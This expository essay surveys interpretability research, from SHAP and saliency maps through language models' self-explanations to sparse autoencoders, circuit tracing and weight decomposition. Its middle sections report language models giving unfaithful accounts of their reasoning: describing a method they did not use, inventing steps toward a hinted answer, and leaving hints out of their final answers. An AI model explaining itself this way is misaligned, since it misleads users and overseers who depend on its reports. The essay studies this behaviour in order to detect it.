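Attribution methods summarize a decision by scoring how much each input variable contributed to it. LIME's weights are such scores. Another common method, SHAP, adapts a technique from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the players are the input variables, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for some baseline.

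SHAP usually takes an average over many cases as the baseline, but the arithmetic is easier with a single patient at 37 degrees with a pulse of 70. The hospital network gives these scores:

| Temperature | Pulse | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 70 | −0.5 |
| 39 | 70 | 0 |
| 37 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 39 | 100 | 1.5 |

To explain the last patient, SHAP starts from the baseline and changes one variable at a time. Changing the temperature first adds 0.5, and then changing the pulse adds 1.5. In the other order, the pulse adds nothing and the temperature adds 2. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the temperature gets 1.25 and the pulse gets 0.75. These add up to 2, the whole difference between the two patients.

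Such scores are easy to overinterpret. For the cold patient at 35 degrees with a pulse of 70, the network's score is 1.5, and since the pulse matches the baseline's, the temperature gets all of the +2 difference from the baseline. Raising the temperature to 37 would make this patient routine, so the +2 doesn't mean that a higher temperature makes the patient more urgent. In the two-switch network, when "both on" is compared with a baseline of "both off", each switch adds 1 if flipped first and subtracts 1 if flipped second. Both therefore get a score of zero, even though turning off either one changes the output.

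*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is a general problem. The proof covers methods whose scores add up to the difference from the baseline and which, when the variables don't interact, give each variable the score it would have gotten alone. Both properties sound desirable, and SHAP has both. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each variable along a straight path from the baseline to the case. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, infinitely many pairs of models have the same scores but behave completely differently near the case. Someone who sees only the scores therefore can't, in general, do better than guess whether raising a variable would raise or lower the output.

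The problem comes largely from the baseline. The scores have to account for the whole difference between the baseline and the case, while a refused applicant wants to know what a modest change to her own application would do. For a tiny change, measuring how steeply the output responds at that point is more reliable. Researchers do make this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying clinical trials who took scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

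The theorem is about what holds for every model in a flexible class, so SHAP may still do well on a particular model, and it answers such questions correctly for linear ones. But the team also found failures on average, in theory for some simple models and in tests on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out, which is Pomerleau's method with a more precise question.

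*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each variable one score can fail even for very simple functions if they involve a group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead, and proves that this can work where individual scores can't. A user then has to make sense of the groups, which is easier if each is, say, a recognizable part of a picture.

For images, attribution methods usually produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the output. Rudin shows maps for one photograph that look essentially the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". Such maps tend to highlight edges, and a neat outline of a dog looks like a good explanation when the label is "husky". A user who also saw the "flute" map could tell that the outline doesn't explain why the model chose one label over the other.

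In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied a more drastic "sanity check" to saliency maps by producing them for untrained networks. An untrained network has learned nothing about dogs, so a method that reveals what a network has learned shouldn't produce a convincing map from one. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, report that explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. The check takes little compute and anyone with the model can run it, but passing it shows only that a map depends on training, not that the map is right.

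### Rudin's objection and a reply from medicine

All these methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a finished model without being part of it. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because if one matched the model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

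A short explanation can be accurate, as "an odd number of switches is on" is for the ten-switch model. But Rudin would replace the network with that sentence, because she argues that if people can find a good enough explanation, they should use it to make decisions directly. She says they could do this for COMPAS. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offenses predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS does. Her argument is strong where such a model exists, but it doesn't help anyone who has to use a model that nobody can replace.

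Hatherley and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations in medicine can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either, and people rely on them anyway. In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they saw saliency maps than when they saw only the system's output. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Wang and Yin found in 2021 that post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, which is half of the test for a rationale.

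The defense also cites less encouraging results. In one study, empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. In others, explanations made people defer to the system more, or made the person and machine together perform worse than they did without an explanation. Hatherley and colleagues suggest precautions, such as having doctors make their own judgment before they see the system's recommendation.

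The two sides partly answer different questions. Rudin asks whether an explanation correctly describes what the model computes, while the radiology study measures whether doctors make better decisions. A saliency map could help by making a doctor look again at one corner of an X-ray, even if it revealed little about the model's reasons. The radiology result therefore supports using the maps for that task, but it doesn't show that they describe the model accurately, and someone investigating whether a model discriminates needs an accurate description.

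In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues discuss a manager who turns down a proposal and says it is for lack of money, when the real reason is that it would affect the manager's own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to say no, but if someone believes the explanation and finds the money, the manager will still refuse. A language model's explanation can mislead in the same way, by giving a good reason that isn't the real one.

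### Asking a language model

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and it will usually reply fluently. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares one such reply with what happened inside the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers traced which internal features influenced one another and found that the model had used two other routes in parallel, one to estimate the rough size of the sum and one to work out its last digit. If the estimate is around 92 and the last digit is 5, for example, the answer has to be 95.

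Claude's reply describes a correct way to add, but not the way Claude does it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way to add. The mistake is hard to catch from outside because, whenever Claude adds correctly, its answer matches the one the described method would give.

In other cases, the researchers found the stated steps inside the model. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, for example, they found that it took the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backward, inventing steps that led to the hinted answer.

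Most people who receive an explanation can't look inside the model, so researchers have also devised tests that use only text. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) supplies the information the model said was missing. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to say which film's director died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change the model's answer.

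The overall results are mixed. In one set of three small open models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable in a second set of models or when the first set had six options instead of four. The clearest finding was that an irrelevant sentence had more effect when Rastogi added it to the option named in the model's output than to one that wasn't mentioned. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact described as missing.

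### Hints that go unmentioned

Another test plants a reason for an answer and checks whether the model reports using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each model received 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favored that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that someone had obtained it by breaking into the answer key. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young had another language model judge whether the chain of thought in each of these cases acknowledged the hint.

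On average, models acknowledged the hints they were given in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. The exact figures depend on the judging procedure. A second procedure, which combined keywords with three other language models, put the average at 82.6%, and for one model the two procedures differed by about 30 percentage points.

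The final answers, which are all that many users read, mentioned the hint much less often. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, against 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because an answer is usually shorter than the reasoning behind it and nobody had asked the models to list everything that influenced them. Still, a user who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

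Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. They tested three small models, whose chains of thought failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. Replacing some of these chains with three dots often changed the answer, so the written reasoning had mattered even though it omitted the hint. When given 16 attempts at a question with the professor hint, Gemma, a small Google model, mentioned the hint at least once about 90% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in the question's formatting or metadata.

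This is a fair correction to the idea that such reasoning is uninformative. But a reader normally sees one explanation, not 16, and the hint was what changed the answer. Someone who doesn't know about the hint will mispredict the model's answer when the hint points to a different option, so an explanation can be accurate in what it says and still omit the reason for the answer.

### Predicting from the explanation

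The most direct check is the prediction test itself, with one guess before seeing the explanation and one after. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran it on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no judgments about cases from real datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit. Other language models then predicted what the same model would decide about a similar case, usually one that differed in one or two details. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

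gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the error rate falls from 20% to 15%, a gain of 25%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. So the explanations contained information about how the models decide, but even the best left nearly two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

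Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors into getting the new case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car drive on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, though a reader relying on that principle would have predicted that it would let the car drive on again.

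People benefit from explanations too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked participants to predict how a "robot" (GPT-4) would answer changed versions of yes-or-no questions. Both people and language models predicted better with GPT-4's explanations than without them. A weaker predictor model gained about twice as much as a stronger one. The gain also depended on how the researchers had changed the questions, so a gain measured on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

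The evidence is less clear on whether the explanations improve as models grow. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and found that the success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found steady improvement with size in one family of open models but no clear trend among proprietary models. In Young's study, size explained very little of the variation.

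An explanation can also sound self-aware without being good. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could recognize a teenager's writing, then told them the correct answers and asked them to explain their judgments. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, and 68 of its 114 explanations used some form of the word "stereotype". In one comparison, it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six. This is only one model, but its results are a good reason not to treat fluent self-criticism as evidence of insight.

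### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations come only from general knowledge about how such questions work, in which case another model could write equally good ones. They had other models explain the same answers. The models' own explanations helped predictors more, even when the outside explainer was the stronger model. This suggests that a model has some access to information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks, an idea that *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the privileged access hypothesis.

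The same review cites a contrary result from Song and colleagues (2026), who found that models could predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their outputs are, no better than they could predict other models'. Models may have privileged access to only some facts about themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models often need extra training before they can describe their internal workings, and that after this training they describe their own workings more accurately than other models trained to describe them. However, the researchers needed to know what was happening inside the models to train and check them, so this method requires more than studying behavior.

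*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that text alone can't settle where a model's explanation comes from. When a model explains an answer it has already given, it runs a new computation, which may or may not use the information that produced the answer. Suppose a hint changed the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention the hint. The second computation may not have used the hint at all, or the hint may have shaped the explanation without being mentioned. The text is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to examine the model's activations as it writes the explanation to tell which happened.

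## Finding meaning in the weights and activations

A researcher who examines a model's activations also needs to know what they represent. Mechanistic interpretability aims to find this out by turning a network's numbers into an account of the steps it carries out. According to *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an explanation should be understandable to people, testable in controlled experiments and precise enough to guide changes to the model's behavior. The parameter test applies much the same standard to a single number.

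### A network that adds around a circle

One small network has passed this kind of test almost completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means that the count returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock's hours start again after 12. The sum of 100 and 30, for example, is 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized them but did badly on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. By then it had learned this method:

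1. The embedding turns each number into a position on a circle. It represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, so each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn. The network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the positions of a and b into the position of their sum. They use the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
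3. For each possible answer c, the last weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The network adds up the results from the five circles and outputs the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the top score on every circle. A wrong answer can come very close on one circle, which is why the network needs several. For 100 + 30, with all circles counting equally, the scores of the right answer and one wrong answer are:

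| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues worked out this method largely from two tables of weights. The first is the embedding, which has 128 numbers for each of the 113 inputs. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of values into waves, and found that only six of 56 frequencies were substantially present. The rest of the network significantly used five of them. The second table links the MLP's 512 units to the 113 answers. It is the product of two weight matrices with no activation function in between, so any mixing by a matrix M and its inverse cancels out. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the table's 57,856 numbers with an error of less than 0.55%.

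These numbers therefore have a meaning. For example, 44 units are used for the circle with k = 14. Each unit has 113 weights in the second table, one for each possible answer c, and these weights rise and fall with c in a wave of that frequency. Each weight is the height of the wave at one answer. A reader who knows the wave can predict all 113 weights, though nobody could work out the wave from just one of them.

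The researchers confirmed this reading by intervening on the network. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the network's scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. For 433 of the 512 units, they replaced the activations with the values of a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency, and the network's accuracy stayed the same. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's activations that the last weights use, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

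It helped that the researchers knew what the network was supposed to compute and that the mathematics was familiar. But the analysis still took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues expected larger models to require automated methods. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that different training settings can produce different circuits for this task, and sometimes a different mechanism altogether. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures, and language models use similar circles for addition.

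### Dictionaries of features

A language model does too many things for the mathematics of one task to suggest which directions to look for. Sparse dictionary learning searches for them automatically. It assumes superposition, with only a few features present at a time. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as

x ≈ z1 × d1 + z2 × d2 + … + zm × dm

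where x is the list of activations in a layer, each d is a direction, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. The directions make up the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has units. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard objective:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|z1| + |z2| + … + |zm|)

Here x̂ is the sum above, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes using many directions at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A recovered feature is a direction d together with its strength z for each input.

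The second term matters in the pentagon network, which stored five features in two units, because even when all five directions are known, infinitely many combinations of them produce any given pair of activations. For the activations 1.31 and 0.95, the exact combination with the smallest second term is A and B at full strength, which is correct if those features were present. But when A and C are present together, the exact combination with the smallest second term is B alone, so the method works only if such pairs are rare.

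Dictionaries for language models are too large for people to label by hand. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 entries for a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. A program collects the passages that activate an entry most strongly, and a language model describes what they have in common. Another model uses this description to judge which words in other passages activate the entry. Researchers can also change an entry's strength and see whether the model's output changes as the description suggests. Early dictionaries had entries for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and researchers have since built dictionaries for models as large as GPT-4.

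But a dictionary can reproduce activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder they tried explained 71% of the variation in the activations. Three found only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best found 43%. Almost all the directions the autoencoders found belonged to the most common features. When all features were equally common, one type found nearly all 3,200 directions, while another found only three.

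Because nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with baselines in which some of the numbers were random and had to stay fixed or close to their starting values. The baselines scored 0.87 on how well their labels worked, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 on targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72. Good scores are therefore not enough to show that a dictionary is meaningful. The results don't prove that ordinary dictionaries are meaningless, because training could still change the directions in the loosest baseline considerably. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start.

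Networks that have learned nothing can also have readable-looking features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) built dictionaries for language models with random weights, much as Adebayo's team had tested saliency maps on untrained networks. In many cases, especially for larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models, possibly because text itself consists of rare features, such as particular words, and a random network preserves this structure. Most entries for the random networks responded to only one or a few words, while entries in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Training produced this difference, but the usual score doesn't measure it.

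The results also depend on chance. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% appeared across the different starts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of the features a model uses. That seems right, so a feature's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

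### From features to circuits

A dictionary lists what a layer represents but doesn't explain how the network gets from one layer to the next. Circuit tracing, the method behind Anthropic's account of how Claude adds, is meant to explain those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. In the paper's cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training again penalizes both reconstruction error and the use of many features at once.

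The researchers replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with transcoder features. The replacement's top prediction for the next word fragment matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it, which is low fidelity for a surrogate. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the remaining errors back as fixed corrections and hold the attention patterns constant, so that the outputs match exactly. The direct influence of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. A diagram of these influences is called an attribution graph.

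In one example, the model correctly completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating features that promote the first letter of each word, which support the output "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym that has already begun with N.

Real graphs are much messier than this summary. Ameisen and colleagues remove about nine-tenths of the features, which reduces the behavior explained by about 20% and often still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. They test a graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The responses generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

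The graph leaves some of the computation unexplained. The fixed corrections contribute to the output, but the graph doesn't show where they come from. The original method also didn't explain why attention moved information from one word to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) began to explain this. A graph can also match the model's output while misrepresenting how the model computed it. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy network that computes its output in several consecutive steps. Cross-layer transcoders rewrote it as a sum of one-step shortcuts, because the penalty on active features can favor this. Outsiders can check for such problems on open models, since Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model features, reports that several groups have re-implemented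 the method for them.

Both methods rely more on activations than on weights. A sparse autoencoder learns from activations alone. Circuit tracing uses the original attention weights but replaces the MLPs' weights with those of the transcoder. Even the weights between transcoder features are often harder to interpret across all prompts than the graph for a single prompt, because largely unrelated features are still connected. So a person who knows what a model's features are may still not know what a given weight in its file stands for.

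### Training networks with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and made the weights easier to read by setting all but the largest to zero after each training step. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. This gives each unit only a few connections and discourages the network from spreading a concept over many units.

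They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every activation outside the circuit fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the place where the string should end. That value determines which mark the model outputs.

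Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over the text so far, which gives an estimate of how deeply the list is nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to wrongly close a nested list with one bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Someone who knew only the rules of Python would not have predicted the mistake, so the successful prediction is strong evidence that the explanation describes the model and not just the task.

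These networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models. Their alternative is to train a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one and learn translations between the two networks' activations. When they changed the sparse network's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary network became much more likely to output the other mark. They describe this work as preliminary.

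Small circuits don't guarantee that each weight has a meaning across all texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether individual weights do in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage caused by zeroing it, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

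| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 0.4% |

These figures are the best available measure of how rarely a single weight can be interpreted. They may overstate the number of interpretable weights, since a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it does. But they could also leave out some interpretable weights, because a weight that fails may have two or three clear roles that no short rule covers. The comparison between the two models trained on stories is the most informative, because they have the same architecture.

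### Splitting the weights into parts

A different approach leaves the network as it is and looks for meaningful parts within its weights. Suppose a layer turns two inputs into two outputs, and its four weights are the sum of two parts:

| | Input 1 to output 1 | Input 2 to output 1 | Input 1 to output 2 | Input 2 to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part P | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Part Q | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
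| Stored weights | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |

P responds to the sum of the inputs and Q to their difference. The stored 4 means little by itself because it combines 1 from P with 3 from Q. If both inputs are 1, Q contributes nothing, so deleting it would leave the outputs at 4 and 2.

In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues developed two methods for finding such parts, mainly in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits each weight matrix into parts. Like P and Q, each part responds to one direction in the incoming activations and produces output along one direction in the outgoing ones.

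Any matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the method needs criteria for choosing one. The parts must add up to the original weights, and training also aims to use as few as possible for each input. Removing any combination of the unused parts must leave the output nearly unchanged, so during training a program searches for the combinations whose removal changes it most. Without this removal test, the method could create a separate part for every training example, which would reproduce the outputs without revealing anything about the network.

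The method split the model's 24 main weight matrices into about 10,000 parts that were in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them for each word fragment. Many have recognizable roles. In one attention layer, for example, a part that responds to "it" and one that responds to forms of "to be" work together to detect phrases such as "it is". When the researchers gave the method room for eight times as many parts, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders found more features as their dictionaries grew. This suggests that the number of parts depends more on the network than on the method's settings.

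All the parts together worked almost as well as the original model. But when the researchers kept only the parts marked as necessary for each input, the model performed only as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. That seems like a large loss, although replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder had given a similar figure of 10%. The parts marked as unnecessary also affected the outputs more than they should have. A short search for damaging combinations of these parts found some that changed the outputs moderately, and a search 16 times as long found some that changed them drastically.

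Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the weights by hand. They found a part that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its outgoing direction to favor the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects, and the researchers admit that they picked an easy case. Still, the edit comes close to passing the parameter test for a real language model, since they said what some weights did and correctly predicted the effect of changing them. But the meaning belonged to a pattern across a whole matrix, not to any single number.

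Decomposing an entire model takes a lot of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the parts that handle chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large remainder. Extracting the parts of a four-layer model that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, took about 7% of the computation needed to decompose the whole model. In a 12-layer model, they deleted and rewired memorized sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. Targeting chosen inputs makes decomposition more practical, but researchers can't tell from a successful edit what is in the remainder.

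### Several circuits that fit equally well

More than one explanation of a network can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Its task was the two-switch task, where the output is 1 if exactly one switch is on. Many circuits reproduced the network's behavior perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the activations, and both got perfect scores, each in several places in the network.

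A network could use either of two algorithms to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. It could check that at least one switch is on and that they are not both on. Or it could check for "first on, second off" and "first off, second on", and accept either. The two algorithms give the same output for all four inputs, so they differ only in their intermediate steps, and the usual tests of those steps were not strict enough to tell them apart.

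Language models have a similar problem. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, discusses an example from Goodfire in which removing 18 units from a model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz ran similar experiments on three smaller models, but did not test those 18 units. For each question, he selected 12 units and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as Simba. This changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer, so neither was the only circuit responsible for it.

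The conclusion can also depend on the choice of intervention. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a model about capital cities. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. Giving the selected units the activations they had on other questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model's preference for the right answer depended on them even though they carried no detectable information about the particular capital. Researchers would normally take the zeroing results alone as good evidence that the selected units helped the model recall the capital.

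*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that researchers who make different but defensible choices in their analysis can find circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. This is more serious than describing the same mechanism in two ways, because researchers could draw different conclusions about what the model would do. They should therefore report the other circuits and interventions they tried, not only the one that worked.

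Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Any explanation that lets people reliably predict or change a model's behavior may be enough if that is all they want, but finding out how the model really works requires a stricter standard.

### Partial or complete understanding

Researchers disagree about which of these aims to pursue. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who had done most of the work on the modular-addition network, announced that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called on more researchers to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and to measure progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. For example, a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its user would count as progress if it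 caught more cases than simpler alternatives, even if most of the network remained unexplained. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he emphasized problems that researchers can study in today's models.

The results so far give this position some support. Dictionaries miss features and change with the random starting point of training, and attribution graphs leave out part of the computation, yet both can suggest experiments that work. Waiting for a complete explanation would mean giving up these uses. A proxy task also lets researchers check a method by measuring whether it improves the result, which a convincing label doesn't allow.

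The Alignment Forum post *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, by a researcher who worked on weight-sparse networks, takes the other side. It argues that the ambitious program's failure has been exaggerated, and that circuits have become simpler and more faithful to the networks they describe. It also argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to choose between hypotheses that are otherwise hard to tell apart. For example, the bracket circuit led researchers to a mistake they might not otherwise have looked for.

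A 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that focusing on task scores can distract researchers from asking what they have learned about the model. Methods that look inside a model take extra work, but the pragmatic approach compares them with methods that don't. Researchers then keep the methods that score better, whether or not those methods produced any understanding. The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. In the forum version, the author complains that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the descriptions can be made up. The warning is fair, but researchers could address the problem by reporting both what they understood and whether it helped with the task.

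The deeper disagreement is about whether large networks have explanations short enough for people to use. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page from Stanford, argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. The comparison is encouraging because researchers can inspect every number in a network and repeat any experiment, but it doesn't show that short explanations exist, since nobody designed what the networks learned.

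The two sides still disagreed in late 2026. The ambitious program has made progress on explaining weights, which earlier methods largely left aside. But the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is less than a thousandth the size of the larger GPT-OSS model, and their explanation of it is incomplete. Researchers in the pragmatic program can already use partial explanations of much larger models, as long as they don't mistake success on a task for a complete explanation. Targeted decomposition may suit both sides, because it aims to explain the weights faithfully, but only for the behavior someone needs to understand.

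## Whether one kind of opacity brings the other

People who study a network's weights and activations usually hope that interpreting these numbers will also explain the network's behavior. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among researchers in explainable AI that a model is opaque both because it is complex and because it is "sub-symbolic", meaning that its parts don't stand for things as words do. Landgrebe and Smith (2021) emphasize this lack of meaning. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* quotes the complaint that networks are opaque "because there is no inherent meaning to the hidden nodes".

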